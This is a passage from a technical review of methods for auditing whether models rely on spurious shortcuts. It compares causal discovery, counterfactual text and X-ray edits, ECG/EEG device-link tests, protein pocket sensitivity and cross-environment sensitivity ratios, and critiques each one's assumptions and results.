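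The auditor still has to choose which changes to make. Some combinations, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage, only show how the model behaves on inputs that will never occur. Changing a single feature also misses any effect it has through other features. The auditor needs a causal graph to include those indirect effects, as in CAFÉ.

For a model like this, FCI adds little to what direct queries can show about reliance. It is more useful when the auditor has only a log of past decisions, for example because the company refuses access to the model or has since replaced it.

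### Removing cues from text

An auditor can't change the scanner in an image by editing a single value, because the choice of scanner affects contrast, sharpness and noise across thousands of pixels. The auditor would need to know how the other scanner would have shown the same patient at the same moment. Text has a similar problem, because deleting a word like "not" also changes the meaning.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used language models to make such edits. Their main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The method has four steps:

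1. A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short program that can check any text.
2. Statistical tests select patterns that are associated with a particular answer in the dataset, and check the association on held-out examples.
3. A screening step looks at cases where the pattern points to the wrong answer. A model that relies on negation words will often answer "contradiction" for pairs that contain one but do not contradict each other.
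4. A language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program checks the removal, and another language model checks the answer. The pattern counts as exploited if the probability of the associated answer falls by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The first two steps reduced 625 suggestions to ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava then audited two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. All ten patterns passed the screening for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Screening alone would have reported four patterns for RoBERTa that the edits did not confirm.

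A cue that fails the test may still affect a model's predictions. The pattern with the strongest association in the dataset combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, and it failed the test on both models. Yet removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the cues confirmed on BERT. The test had only 27 usable edits, and it would need about 120 to detect an effect of this size 80% of the time.

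Edits can also make a cue look more important than it is. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five had slightly altered the correct answer, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all edits did this, and each made a sensible model 70 points less confident of a contradiction, average confidence would fall by 7 points, about as much as in the smallest confirmed effects. This probably does not explain most of the results, because the same edits had almost no effect on RoBERTa for three of the cues that BERT used. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. The edits also often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

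On film reviews, the method found no exploited cues. It selected ten patterns in each of two datasets, such as the presence of "excellent" or "terrible", but had enough examples to test only five in one and eight in the other. Removing the tested patterns changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as the correct result, since these words express the sentiment that the model is meant to detect. However, the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so an edit could replace "excellent" with another word of praise. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied on words of praise. The result also comes from a single training run of one model.

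### Generating the other X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) generated images of how a patient's X-ray might have looked under different conditions. Their generator takes an X-ray together with the patient's age and sex, the direction of the beam and whether there is fluid around the lungs. From these it calculates a code for everything else in the image. The auditor then changes one of the four variables, keeps the code and generates a new image.

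The researchers planted a shortcut involving the view, which is the direction of the beam. The beam enters from the back if the patient can stand, and usually from the front if not. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid, using ten datasets in which the view predicted fluid increasingly well. In the most biased dataset, 81% of back-to-front images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images.

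When the researchers switched only the view, the networks' diagnoses changed in 11% of cases at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Ordinary alterations, such as small shifts and colour changes, had a similar effect at every level of bias, so the networks had not just become more sensitive to change in general.

The trend is more informative than the individual percentages. The 11% could include some real reliance, because even at the lowest level, fluid was almost twice as common in one view as in the other (18% compared with 10%). It could also include side effects of the edits. A separate classifier classified fluid the same way before and after a change of view in only 72.6% of cases. That classifier makes mistakes, but if the edit really added or removed fluid, even a perfect network would change its diagnosis. These side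 effects are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 11% to 47%, because the same generator made the edits for every network.

Generated images also bring back the problem of hidden common causes. The generator learns each view from real hospital images, in which patients who cannot stand may be more likely to have tubes or other devices. Devices were not among the four variables, so changing the view could add or remove them. A network that relied on tubes would then appear to rely on the view. Xing and colleagues assume there are no such hidden causes, and note that they cannot test this from the images and labels alone.

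Some features are harder to edit than others. According to the separate classifiers, the generator changed the view in 99.6% of cases but added or removed fluid in only 66%. If an edit fails to change the fluid, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network ignores fluid.

### Testing a link without changing the feature

Occasionally an exact change is possible, as when software recomputes an EEG recording with another reference. In *PhysioTRACE*, this changed the classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings when it had learned the shortcut, and for 13.8% when it had not. Because even a classifier that hasn't learned the shortcut can change its decision, an auditor needs a control.

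There is no equivalent calculation for the machine that recorded an ECG, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity. *PhysioTRACE* instead gives some test recordings more weight than others, so that the link between device and diagnosis is either the same as in training or reversed. It compares a classifier trained with the link to a control trained on data weighted to remove it:

G = (AUC with the same link − AUC with the link reversed) for the exposed classifier, minus the same difference for the control.

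If G is clearly above zero, the exposed classifier depends on the link. The audit then looks for a direction in the model's internal representation that separates the devices among patients with the same diagnosis, and removes it. It certifies this remedy only if the removal lowers G more than random removals of the same size do, and if the AUC on ordinary data stays within a preset margin (0.02 for the EEG audits and 0.01 for the ECG audits).

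| Audit | G before | G after | Change in ordinary AUC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained on diagnosis only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| EEG, also trained to reconstruct the signal | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, remedy certified |
| ECGFounder, devices barely linked to diagnosis | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance |
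| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, remedy refused |

ECGFounder and CLEF-Small are pretrained ECG models. For CLEF-Small, removing the direction that encodes the device reduced the classifier's reliance on the link between device and diagnosis by 63%, but it also removed information needed for the diagnosis. Removing all device information by default would therefore have made the classifier worse. The device was also harder to identify from CLEF-Small's representation than from ECGFounder's, even though CLEF-Small's classifier relied on the link more.

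The ECG audits cannot show that a classifier uses the device itself. At the main site, 82% of recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other, and the two devices were used on different patients in different years. A classifier given only the patient's age, sex and year of recording had a G of 0.061, higher than that of either ECG model. Reversing the link between device and diagnosis also changes the mix of patients, so G measures reliance on anything associated with the device.

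### Comparing relevant and irrelevant parts of the input

Even when the auditor can set every part of an input exactly, someone has to decide which parts should matter. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. The protein is written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so it is easy to change. In place of an expert's judgement, the paper uses a public database that lists the amino acids in the binding pocket, where the drug attaches.

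For each protein, the researchers altered some amino acids in the pocket and the same number elsewhere. Their score is the typical effect of the changes in the pocket divided by the sum of that effect and the typical effect of the changes elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means both kinds of change have the same effect. If changes in the pocket move the output by 0.7 and changes elsewhere move it by 1.0, the score is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41.

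| Model | AUC | Score | Score when masking | Score when substituting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The most accurate model did not have the highest score, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. But only TAPB scored above 0.5, and only when the researchers replaced amino acids with similar ones instead of masking them. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the claim that any one of them favours the pocket.

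The comparison may also understate how much the models use the pocket. The pocket's amino acids are close together in the string, while the control changes were scattered. DeepConvDTI and DeepDTA process short stretches of the string at a time, so scattered changes disturb more stretches, which could lower the models' scores even if they use the pocket properly. The score also takes the median of positive and negative effects, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the difference in spacing and the limit to a single dataset, and note that the database may omit amino acids that affect binding.

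### Comparing environments

Another approach is to use data from several hospitals or time periods and look for features whose influence on the model varies between them. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR), which needs no causal graph. The auditor chooses one environment as a reference. In every other environment, the auditor replaces a feature's value with a random value from the reference, leaves the other features alone and measures the average size of the change in the output. If S is this average for each environment, then

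NSR = variance of S across environments / (mean of S)².

The method assumes that only spurious features shift between environments, while causal features keep the same distribution and the same effect on the outcome. A causal feature should then have an NSR of zero, and a spurious feature should have a positive NSR.

Suppose a model predicts fractures from bone density and scan brightness, and hospital A is the reference. The table shows S for three other hospitals.

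| Feature | B | C | D | Mean | Variance | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone density | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bone density, if D has older patients | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.19 |

The first two rows give the right answer. In the last row, hospital D treats older patients with thinner bones, so bone density looks almost as suspicious as brightness. Vlontzos and colleagues state this limitation but did not test how much it affects the results. Hospitals often differ in their patients as well as their machines, so this problem could be common.

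The ratio can also miss shortcuts. With only two environments, S has only one value, so the variance is zero for every feature. The variance is also zero if every hospital's brightness differs from the reference by the same amount, even if some images are brighter and others darker. A shortcut that is equally common everywhere also scores zero, just as comparing environments missed the mailboxes in the CADET test.

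If the model's weight on brightness doubles, S becomes 2, 4 and 6, but the NSR is still 0.25. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method can detect a shortcut with a small weight. But for a linear model with a nonzero weight on the feature, the NSR depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between hospitals, so an auditor could calculate it without running the model. The NSR can show that a feature is unstable, but not how much the model relies on it.

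In simulations with at least five environments, the NSR separated causal from spurious features perfectly (AUC of 1.00 in all 30 runs) when the shifts between environments were at least as large as the ordinary variation within each one. The simulated data followed the method's assumptions, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real data meet those assumptions.

The researchers also tested the method on 17,379 records from a bicycle-hire scheme, divided into five periods of the year. Using domain knowledge, they classified eight of the 12 features as causes of demand, including temperature and the hour of the day, and the rest as proxies, such as the month. They report that the best versions of the method placed six of the eight causes among their top seven features, and they give the precision as 0.75. Six out of seven is 0.86, so 0.75 may be the share of the eight causes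 found, or an average over several settings. Choosing seven features at random would give a precision of 0.67 and find 0.58 of the causes, so the improvement is modest either way. On a wine dataset, precision was between 0.50 and 0.57, compared with 0.55 for random choice.

The bicycle data also violate the method's main assumption. Average temperature differed by 6 to 9 °C between periods, so a method that treats shifting features as spurious should flag temperature even though it counts as a cause.

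### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Access needed | Main assumptions | What it can establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery with FCI | Records of features and outputs | Correct test results, faithfulness and true constraints | Which recorded features cause the output or may cause it | Missing a weak influence, or leaving it undecided |
| Setting inputs directly | Queries to a model with named inputs | The chosen cases are realistic and varied | Reliance on each input | Missing interactions and indirect routes |
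| Editing text or images | Queries and a tool for making edits | The edit changes nothing else that matters | Reliance on the edited feature | Mistaking a side effect of the edit for reliance |
| Reversing a link and removing it internally | The model's internal representation and labelled data | Every combination of feature and diagnosis occurs in the data | Reliance on whatever goes with the feature, and whether a remedy is safe | Mistaking a difference in patients for an effect of the device |
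| Comparing environments with the NSR | Queries and data from at least three environments | Only spurious features shift, and by unequal amounts | Which features are unstable | Flagging a cause that shifts, or missing a shortcut that does not |

Direct intervention is the best way to establish reliance when the auditor can make a clean change. An imperfect edit is still better than FCI if it has a good control, such as the same edit applied to networks with different amounts of planted bias. Without such a control, the choice is less clear, because a side effect of the edit can be as misleading as a hidden common cause in the records.

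None of these methods can determine from the model alone whether a feature is legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to models that detect toxic comments, and confirmed all ten cues it selected. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points, while removing words for racial or ethnic groups lowered it by 49. The paper lists both as spurious. Most people would object to a model that treats the mention of an ethnic group as toxic, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits show that the model uses both kinds of words, but judging which it should use requires knowledge about toxicity.

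Each method therefore needs an expert's judgement or a substitute for it. UNMASK relies on a language model to classify patterns as superficial, ISAAC on a database of binding pockets, and the NSR on stability across environments. In the X-ray and ECG audits, the researchers decided in advance that the view or the device was suspect. The substitutes make the audit quicker, but they can be wrong in the same ways as a world graph.

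### Combining discovery, intervention and judgement

The approaches could complement each other, because causal discovery can examine many features cheaply while a good edit takes work. A combined audit could have four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, experts write down which features the model may use and why. They also state which features come before others in time.
2. The auditor runs FCI on the recorded features and outputs with a loose significance threshold. Every feature with an edge to the output becomes a candidate, even if the edge indicates only a hidden common cause. The experts add any feature they distrust, in case FCI has deleted its edge by mistake.
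3. The auditor changes each candidate in many different cases and compares the effect with that of a control edit of similar size.
4. The experts compare the features that changed the output with what they wrote in the first step.

For the network that recognises the scanner, FCI might classify the scanner only as a "possible cause". The auditor could then focus on making convincing edits of the scanner. If these change the output and the control edits do not, the network relies on the scanner. The experts would then judge the scanner to be a shortcut.

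The graph can also improve the edits. If it shows that severity is connected to the choice of scanner, the auditor should give the image generator each patient's severity as well. Otherwise, switching to the portable scanner might also make the patient look more ill.

Disagreements between the two methods are useful too. Suppose the graph contains scanner ↔ Ŷ, which means the scanner is not a cause of Ŷ, but the edits change the output. Then either the edits altered something else or FCI made a mistake, perhaps by missing a weak association elsewhere in the graph. If the graph instead shows a definite cause and the edits have no effect, the auditor should check whether the edits changed the feature.

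UNMASK is the closest existing example, since it selects candidates from data and then tests them by editing. But it selects them by association, not by causal discovery, and nobody seems to have tested whether FCI would improve the selection.

Agreement between causal discovery and intervention is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both can make the same error. If nobody has recorded severity, FCI can wrongly connect the scanner to the output of a network that uses only the lesion. A generator trained on the same hospital's images may also enlarge the lesion when it edits an image to look like a portable scan. The larger lesion will change the network's output, which will seem to confirm that the network relies on the scanner.
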